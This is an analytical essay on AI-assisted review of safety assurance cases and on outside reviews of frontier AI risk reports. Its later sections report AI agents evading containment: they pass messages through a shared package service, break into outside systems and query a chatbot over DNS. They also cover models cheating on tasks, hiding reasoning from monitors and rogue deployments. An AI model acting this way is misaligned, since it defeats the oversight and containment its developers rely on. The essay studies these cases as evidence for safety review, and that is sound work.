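Researchers have put more effort into asking models for defeaters than for whole reviews. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. They compared its answers with 103 known defeaters from the CERN case and 20 from a case about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. The model fully identified more than half, partly identified over a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five reasonable new defeaters for the drone case, including repeated attacks by birds. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, such as doubts about the budget.

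Many of the problems the model missed involved unstated assumptions. For example, one CERN claim depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not raise that doubt. The robot's wet-pavement flaw would be even harder to find this way, because no single claim contains it.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a more developed method, in which GPT-4 received fragments of the cruise control and CERN cases. Three reviewers assessed 171 of the resulting doubts, or defeaters. They judged about 52% to be specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% to be irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. These 171 are the same defeaters on which two safety experts often disagreed, though Rohlinger and colleagues count 172.

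Eight practitioners then tried the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found it especially useful as a check after a first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in this trial came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so using both produced more defeaters than using either alone.

Viger argues that a defeater invented by a language model creates false doubt rather than false confidence, and at worst makes engineers too cautious. That is fair for any single suggestion, but a reviewer who has conscientiously worked through forty may feel that the search is complete, even if the list omitted a real defeater such as rain.

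In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a project report. Comparing the two lists helped clarify the scope of the argument. But the models didn't find the defeater Bloomfield considered key, only its general class. Bloomfield also warns that models with similar training data don't provide independent samples, so a second model may miss much of what the first missed.

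Viger also proposes using models to trace the effects of updates. A model could connect the robot's slower detector with A1 by reading the text, even if the author had recorded no link between them. In preliminary tests, models worked well on very restricted updates, such as replacing one argument template with another. Missing an affected node is a more serious error than raising an unfounded doubt, because the reviewer may never look at that node.

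### Whether more defeaters save a reviewer work

Suppose a model proposes five defeaters for each of the 146 claims in the CERN case, 730 in all. At three minutes each, the authors would need about 36 hours to sort them. If they kept 32%, as Viger's practitioners did, 234 would remain. Each needs at least one node for the doubt and one for the answer, which would add at least 468 nodes to the original 506. At ten minutes a node, the reviewer's reading time would rise from about 84 hours to at least 162.

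This estimate is probably too high, because the case already includes 105 defeaters and many suggestions would repeat them. The extra nodes may also save reviewers some work, since a reviewer who sees that the case already deals with rain doesn't have to think of it. But generating defeaters shifts effort from thinking of doubts to judging them. Bloomfield lists drawbacks including "swamping", distraction and displacing actual thinking, and calls the process somewhat addictive.

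Automatic grading could cut the sorting time. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on the defeaters whose quality the two experts had agreed about, then tested it on 92 that the experts had disagreed about. The classifier predicts the marks for "what" and "why" from 768 numbers that represent each defeater's meaning and from measures of how closely its text matches parts of the assurance case. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84.

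The classifier's score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either expert. Against one expert at a time, the scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The classifier gave the top mark in 169 of 184 cases, and when one expert gives a 1 and the other a 2, a prediction of 2 always matches one of them. The published marks and kappas imply that a program that always gave the top mark would have matched at least one expert in about 93% of the ratings, compared with about 85% for the classifier.

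Even a perfect version of this classifier would only identify doubts that are specific and reasonably explained. A doubt can be specific but irrelevant to safety, such as "The robot may fail if its left rear wheel has a purple tyre". A reviewer short of time needs to know which doubts concern failures that could hurt someone.

Defeater Cards address a different task, recording a doubt so that a later reviewer can understand it. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 documentation criteria and grouped them under six questions. A card for the robot might read as follows.

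| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The brake test doesn't support G4 on wet paving |
| Why? | Water may double the braking distance, and the robot would then hit someone who steps out at 2 metres |
| Who? | Proposed by a language model, confirmed by a brake engineer |
| When? | During and after rain |
| Where? | The brakes, on any paved street |
| How? | Limit the speed to 4 km/h in the wet. Ice remains a risk |

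The card records the reason for the 4 km/h limit, and its "who" entry shows which doubts only a model has examined, so a reviewer can look at those more closely. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on a drone and on a molecular program built from DNA, and leave user studies to future work. They acknowledge that filling in a complete card takes significant time.

They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make the case look robust. Language models make this much easier. A reviewer faced with 234 neatly answered defeaters could easily be impressed by the number.

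### The NASA critique and later progress

In early 2025, Graydon and Lehman reviewed the evidence that language models were fit for work on assurance cases. They found 14 works, of which seven proposed using language models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters and four to translate arguments into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a study of whether the method worked.

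Graydon and Lehman found problems with all of these studies. Some quizzed a model about GSN, but the answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written, but the examples had been published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and they left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown an ability that extended to full safety arguments in any field.

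Later progress has weakened some of their argument. They described models as replicating patterns without grasping principles, and expected them to struggle with unusual cases. That description fits poorly with a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their example of unreliability was a Google search summary that confused programmable electronic systems with personal protective equipment, which is weak evidence about the best models now.

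Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) partly address the complaint about small academic examples in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*. They generated 70 short cybersecurity cases for a commercial wildfire monitoring system. Their tool searched the company's documents for evidence, but 49 of the 356 evidence items had no link to a source. A second program checked whether the evidence supported the claims, and the product's owner rated its explanations 3.06 out of 5 on average. The cases come from a real product, but they contain about five items of evidence each and are much smaller than the CERN case.

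Generated cases may also be weakest in the links between elements, where reviewers most need help. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by GPT-4o with human ones for the same systems. They matched more closely in content than in links, for which the F1 score was 0.18 on one set of cases and 0.50 on another. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one may connect claims better. A generated case can also differ from the human version without being worse.

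The problem with testing models on published examples may get worse as models improve, since a newer model's training data is more likely to include the CERN case and its defeaters. Researchers can avoid this problem only by using unpublished cases.

Other objections concern the people using the models, and a more capable model doesn't answer them. Graydon and Lehman say that supervising a model is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. Viger's trial doesn't answer this question, because it counted the suggestions that practitioners accepted but didn't measure whether they were right to accept them. Graydon and Lehman expect automation to make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. They also suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

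### When the reviewer relies on the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without checking it enough. Yu and colleagues name it as a risk of using models as reviewers, but neither they nor the studies of generated defeaters described here measured it.

The harm depends on how good the tool is. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of the serious flaws in a case. The table shows what happens with a model's help, assuming the model and the reviewer miss flaws independently.

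| Flaws the model finds | Found if the reviewer also searches as before | Found if the reviewer checks only the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% |
| 95% | 98% | 95% |

A reviewer who stops searching and relies on the weakest model finds fewer flaws than one working without a tool. With the strongest model, a reviewer who does the same finds far more flaws than a diligent reviewer working alone, and continuing to search raises the share found by only three percentage points. So automation bias does less harm as models improve, at least in the number of flaws missed. It also gets harder to resist, because a reviewer who searches for days and finds almost nothing new will reasonably wonder why they bother.

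The assumption that reviewers and models make errors independently is optimistic. If both tend to miss unstated assumptions, a careful reviewer adds less than the table shows. A model that handles most cases well could also do poorly on unusual ones, and autonomous systems produce many unusual cases.

Institutions may therefore have to make sure that checking happens. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends that US agencies using models to help write regulations design their processes so that staff actually oversee the work, even though some of the models' flaws may recede. The Nimrod case showed that a signature on a form wouldn't be enough.

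### Bloomfield on understanding

Reviewers have to take responsibility for the decision and explain it, which a count of the flaws they found doesn't measure. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that assurance cases exist largely to demonstrate and communicate understanding, and that automation should be judged by its effect on understanding as well as by its speed.

Bloomfield draws on the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who has read a fluent summary of the robot's stopping argument may feel sure they understand it, then find that they can't say where the 2 metres came from.

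Bloomfield and others have built a tool that assembles assurance cases automatically from theories, evidence and a top claim. They hoped it would reduce errors and make cases easier to review. Bloomfield then looked for defeaters to those hopes and identified five main ones. (The judgements in the last column are not Bloomfield's.)

| Doubt | What could go wrong | Would better models help? |
|---|---|---|
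| Unreliable models | The case looks plausible but contains errors that reviewers struggle to detect | Yes, though the errors that remain may be subtler |
| Scarce theories | A field has no reusable theories to build on, so the tool saves nothing | Probably, if models can draft theories for experts to check |
| Opaque theories | Checking a theory takes as much understanding as reviewing the case itself | Partly, by explaining the theory |
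| Poorer discussion | Reviewers receive a finished argument and miss the challenges and surprises of working through it | Not by themselves |
| Lost contact with reality | The case is consistent but detached from how the system operates | Partly, if they have good operating data |

The doubt about discussion is the most awkward for anyone who wants to lower cognitive load. In the 2025 slides, Bloomfield distinguishes struggle that produces understanding from struggle that gets in the way. Working out why the robot needs 2 metres helps reviewers understand the case, while searching four documents for the braking distance mostly gets in the way. A tool that delivered a finished verdict would remove both kinds of effort, so a good tool would do the search and leave the reasoning to the reviewer.

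Bloomfield proposes deliberately restoring some of the effort through "designed friction", which means pauses and prompts that make reviewers question an automated result before they accept it. For example, the tool might ask the robot's reviewer to write down how the brakes could fail before it displays the model's list of possible failures.

Bloomfield also proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It would include the simplifications the case relies on and how people have challenged them. An individual writes a Personal Understanding Statement to set out what they understand about the system and its evidence, which doubts remain, and why they consider this sufficient. This statement extends the sentencing statement of Assurance 2.0. The person approving the robot might have to explain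 why one braking distance is acceptable for every street and admit any unease about A1.

These proposals are untested, and Bloomfield calls the work preliminary. They would add to the reviewer's workload, which may be worthwhile, but automation would have to save at least as much time as they take. Reviewers could also come to treat the Personal Understanding Statements as a formality. A model could write a convincing one for a reviewer who understood nothing, so an assessor would probably have to question the reviewer face to face.

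### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could test most of this in one experiment. They would need an unpublished assurance case of about 100 nodes, complete with its evidence, and would plant several serious flaws in it. By running a current model beforehand, they could make sure that it found some of the flaws and missed others. They would then assign experienced reviewers at random to four groups:

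- **No aid:** reviewers work as they do now.
- **Checklist:** reviewers get a list of common defeaters.
- **Model:** reviewers get the model's review at the start.
- **Model with friction:** reviewers get the same review, but only after writing down their own doubts.

The researchers would record the flaws found, the false alarms accepted, the hours spent and how far the reviewers agreed on a verdict. A week later, without the aids, each reviewer would explain the main argument aloud and then judge an update, such as a detector that is more accurate but slower. Bloomfield suggests similar checks, including giving reviewers plausible but flawed output and seeing whether they can defend their reasoning without the tool.

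The flaws that the model missed would be the best test of automation bias. If reviewers without an aid found 60% of them and reviewers with the model found 30%, relying on the model would have halved the chance of finding them. With one such flaw per reviewer, the researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At ten minutes a node, 160 reviewers would spend about 2,700 hours reading in total. Planting several such flaws per reviewer would reduce the number of people needed.

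If the model group found more flaws in less time and still coped with the update, most of the worry about understanding would seem misplaced. If it found more flaws but couldn't judge the update, regulators would have to choose between a better verdict and a reviewer who could explain it, unless the group with friction achieved both. If the checklist did as well as the model, developers could avoid a lot of work. The model's results would soon be out of date, so the researchers should keep the flawed case secret and repeat the trial when stronger models appear.

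## What reviews of driverless cars and frontier AI have shown

Until someone runs a trial like that, the nearest substitute is the record of real reviews. The rules for driverless cars are older, but the record for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is more informative because outside reviewers have published what they read, how long they took and what they couldn't check. Neither field has tested reviewers with planted flaws, so these records can't show what share of flaws reviewers missed.

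### Assessing driverless cars

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. It consists largely of long lists of topics for the case to address, and the assessor checks that the case covers each topic or justifies leaving it out. The delivery robot's developer would probably have thought about wet paving if it had worked through such a list.

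The assessor may work for the developer if they are independent enough of the team that built the product. A favourable assessment means that the case meets the standard, not that the car is safe.

The law in most places asks for less than this, or has only recently begun to ask for it.

| Place | Who decides | Where a safety case comes in |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards | In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments |
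| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment | In April 2025 the department proposed that applicants should submit a safety case |
| Britain | Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles, which should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The Law Commissions, whose proposals the Act largely follows, recommended that applicants submit one |
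| Countries that apply UN rules | National approval authorities | The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents for automated lane keeping, and a January 2026 draft of a broader regulation calls for a safety case |

The British government planned to bring its Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the Act has not yet produced any completed reviews. A duty to submit a case also doesn't guarantee that the office receiving it has enough engineers to judge it.

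Outside assessors seem to have published little about any developer's complete assurance case. In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and its training for emergency crews. Both affect safety, but they are a small part of the argument that a car can drive itself.

In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

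Stopping after a collision and then moving out of traffic are both sensible rules, but the second became dangerous when combined with a mistake about where the pedestrian was. People who expect reviewers to be overloaded worry about this kind of interaction. But California did not then base its permits on a review of a safety case, so the crash can't show whether a reviewer would have found the flaw or lost track of it.

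### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), dealt with sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose.

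The risk reports are assurance cases written in ordinary prose. The pilot report lists nine ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argues that each adds little risk. It bases this argument on three general claims: Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

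Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report was reviewed by its own staff and by METR, an outside group that tests what frontier models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is 22 pages long. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only the section on the risk that models could automate research and development.

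| | Pilot (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Sabotage (Opus 4.6) | Automated R&D (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR published it | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Days between | 69 | 29 | 63 |
| Claims that METR rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims it fully agreed with | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Claims with a significant fault in the reasoning | 3 | 8 | 3 |

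(METR (2026) published two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, one for the report as it first arrived and one for a revised report. The table uses the first. For the R&D section it uses the updated review.)

These figures are elapsed days, not hours of work, and include waiting for answers and Anthropic's check for confidential material. Reviewing the single section took more than twice as long as reviewing the whole Opus 4.6 sabotage report, so the length of a case does not reliably predict how long its review will take.

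METR accepted the main conclusion each time, but it agreed less with the sabotage arguments in the second report than in the first. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Part of the reason may be that models become more capable with each release, which makes it harder to argue that they are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### What access allowed METR to find

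Some of METR's findings depended on information that was not in the published report. For the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, including several about how the company had trained Claude's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

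Anthropic had been mistaken about its own model. Even a reviewer with unlimited working memory would not have discovered this by reading the argument, because the relevant facts were in the company's training records.

Having read an earlier version also helped METR notice a missing claim. The 2025 report explicitly relied on the claim that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left that claim out, which substantially weakens the argument that Claude won't sabotage research at other companies. A reviewer who hadn't read the 2025 report would have had to think of the missing claim unprompted.

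METR also found a weakness shared by the arguments about three of the eight sabotage pathways in the Opus 4.6 case. All three relied on Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour, which METR thought might miss problems if the model recognised that it was being tested, so METR marked down the reasoning on each. This is a modest success for human review, since people who think assurance cases overload reviewers worry most about whether they can trace shared weaknesses. However, the case had 15 main claims, so the dependencies were fairly easy to track.

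METR could also compare the report with its own tests. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. These findings and misbehaviour reported by others suggested that Anthropic's assessment had missed some things and might have missed more.

One criticism from the pilot review supports advocates of structured arguments. METR complained that the report didn't make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Anyone drawing a GSN diagram would at least have to decide which claim each piece of evidence supported, though the diagram wouldn't automatically show which evidence was critical.

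### Sixteen answers to one question

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had initially called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none stood by their first answer.

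In its first review of Opus 4.6, METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured the five respondents, but it accepted that all of them had changed their answers. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) lists this as a significant issue in its summary, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

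The evidence was very simple, sixteen answers to one question, but it still took a second review to correct the count. METR hadn't received the relevant detail the first time, so the size of the argument can't explain the error.

METR read the survey questions and found a worse problem. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 2% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. Even 16 negative answers therefore could not establish that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

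### What the reviewers could not settle

| Question | What stood in the way | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| How much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models? | Anthropic supplied estimates that METR could not directly verify | Access |
| Did employees agree with the company's answers about the ten assumptions? | METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published | Access and time |
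| Did Opus 4.6 behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests? | The report had no detailed analysis of this | Missing research |
| How well could Opus 4.6 hide its reasoning if someone trained it to? | The report had no direct measurement | Missing research |
| Would a model automate AI research before other dangerous fields? | METR lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons | Expertise |

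None of these is a complaint that the argument was too large to follow. That is some evidence against the overload claim, but it is weaker than it looks because reviewers who can list the documents they didn't receive still can't list connections they failed to notice. If METR's staff had lost track of something important, they wouldn't have known to report it.

The missing research may be the hardest limit to remove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verification is therefore premature. A brake engineer who doubts the robot's stopping distance can order a test on wet paving. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model would try to escape human control, so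 more staff and better access would solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and found that they had little influence on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

Private explanations are a bigger obstacle for outside readers. METR dropped several objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic answered them in correspondence. One answer explained why the model was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR marks these cases clearly, but readers who can't see the correspondence have to trust METR's judgment that the answers were good.

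### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR's review of the automated R&D section shows why approval is a poor measure of a case's quality. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

METR agreed because Opus 4.6 had since been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field, and because METR's own tests had found limits to its abilities. This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk. But a regulator who recorded only that METR agreed would have a false impression of Anthropic's argument, and a reviewer deciding before release would not have had those months of public use to draw on.

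The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the reviews were right. Even if the true chance had been 5%, which is far too high to call very low, there would still have been a 95% chance of no catastrophe.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, because it and METR were still piloting the process. It vetoed neither, although one concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It also allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants to limit this kind of control over publication to redactions in future.

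### Four companies in one month

METR has also tried assessing companies directly instead of reviewing their arguments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March.

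METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop.

The developer supplies the evidence and someone else writes the argument, much as Haddon-Cave wanted for military aircraft after the Nimrod inquiry. This avoids one source of confirmation bias, since METR had no product to defend. However, METR is unusually frank about how its wish to protect its relationships with the companies affected what it wrote. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor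 particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies could not veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement. They could still redact their own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. A reader therefore learns METR's view of the industry but little about which company has the weakest safeguards.

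### How quickly new models arrive

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one every three months. METR's reviews took 29 to 69 days, so a review can fit between two Opus releases with little time to spare. Anthropic also released two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while METR was working on the pilot. When METR finished its review of the automated R&D section, it had to add that the conclusions did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

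More staff could in principle solve this. With a major release every 91 days, a 29-day review would occupy one team for about a third of the time and a 69-day review for about three-quarters. Four developers releasing at that pace would need between 1.3 and 3 such teams. METR describes its team only as small, but a government or an industry could surely afford several, though finding people with the right skills might be harder than paying them.

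Adding reviewers wouldn't remove every delay, because only the developer can answer some of their questions. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and some of these took several rounds of messages. A larger team of reviewers might ask more questions without getting faster replies.

The reports are also slightly out of date before any review begins. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. If a review then took four to ten weeks, its readers would get an assessment of evidence two to three months old, which is roughly the time between Opus releases.

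No outside review of that report had started when Mowshowitz wrote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request one but had not done so. The lack of a request is a separate problem from cognitive load and much easier to fix.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a developer's version of the first premise of the overload claim, although OpenAI was writing about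 the difficulty of building such cases, not reading them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards each time before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

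Reviewing models during training as well as before release would require more reviews. Suppose a company develops four major models a year and reviews a safety case for each at three points: before a long training run continues, before staff use the model and before the public does. If each of the twelve reviews took 29 days, one team would spend 348 days a year on them. Later reviews of the same model should be shorter, especially if change analysis can identify the parts that need rechecking. But there may also be less time between stages than between releases.

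OpenAI will also have outsiders examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include a secure on-site workplace and discussions with employees, which could improve on METR's single interview at Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

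### When incidents tested the assessments

Within four months, an incident provided a rough test of METR's four-company assessment. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been isolated from one another had left messages in an internal service for fetching software components and had used the same service to reach the internet.

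The break-in is better evidence of how quickly such an assessment expires than of a mistake by METR. METR had assessed the agents in use up to mid-March, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that may not have existed then. METR had also warned that rogue deployments would probably become much harder to stop in the following months. It planned its next assessment for late 2026, several months after the break-in.

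The agents' route is also a real example of the kind of flaw in the robot's braking argument. It is sensible to isolate each agent for safety and to let agents fetch standard software for convenience. A reviewer who checked the two measures separately could have approved both, and would have found the problem only by asking whether isolated agents could leave things for one another in a service they all used.

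After OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with several layers of containment, another agent found a gap on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching, the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

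OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers to block that route. Teams of its strongest models now search for other ways out. They might suit a search with no natural end better than a person working through a list, but someone still has to judge whether a week without a successful escape means the containment works or the models have also missed something.
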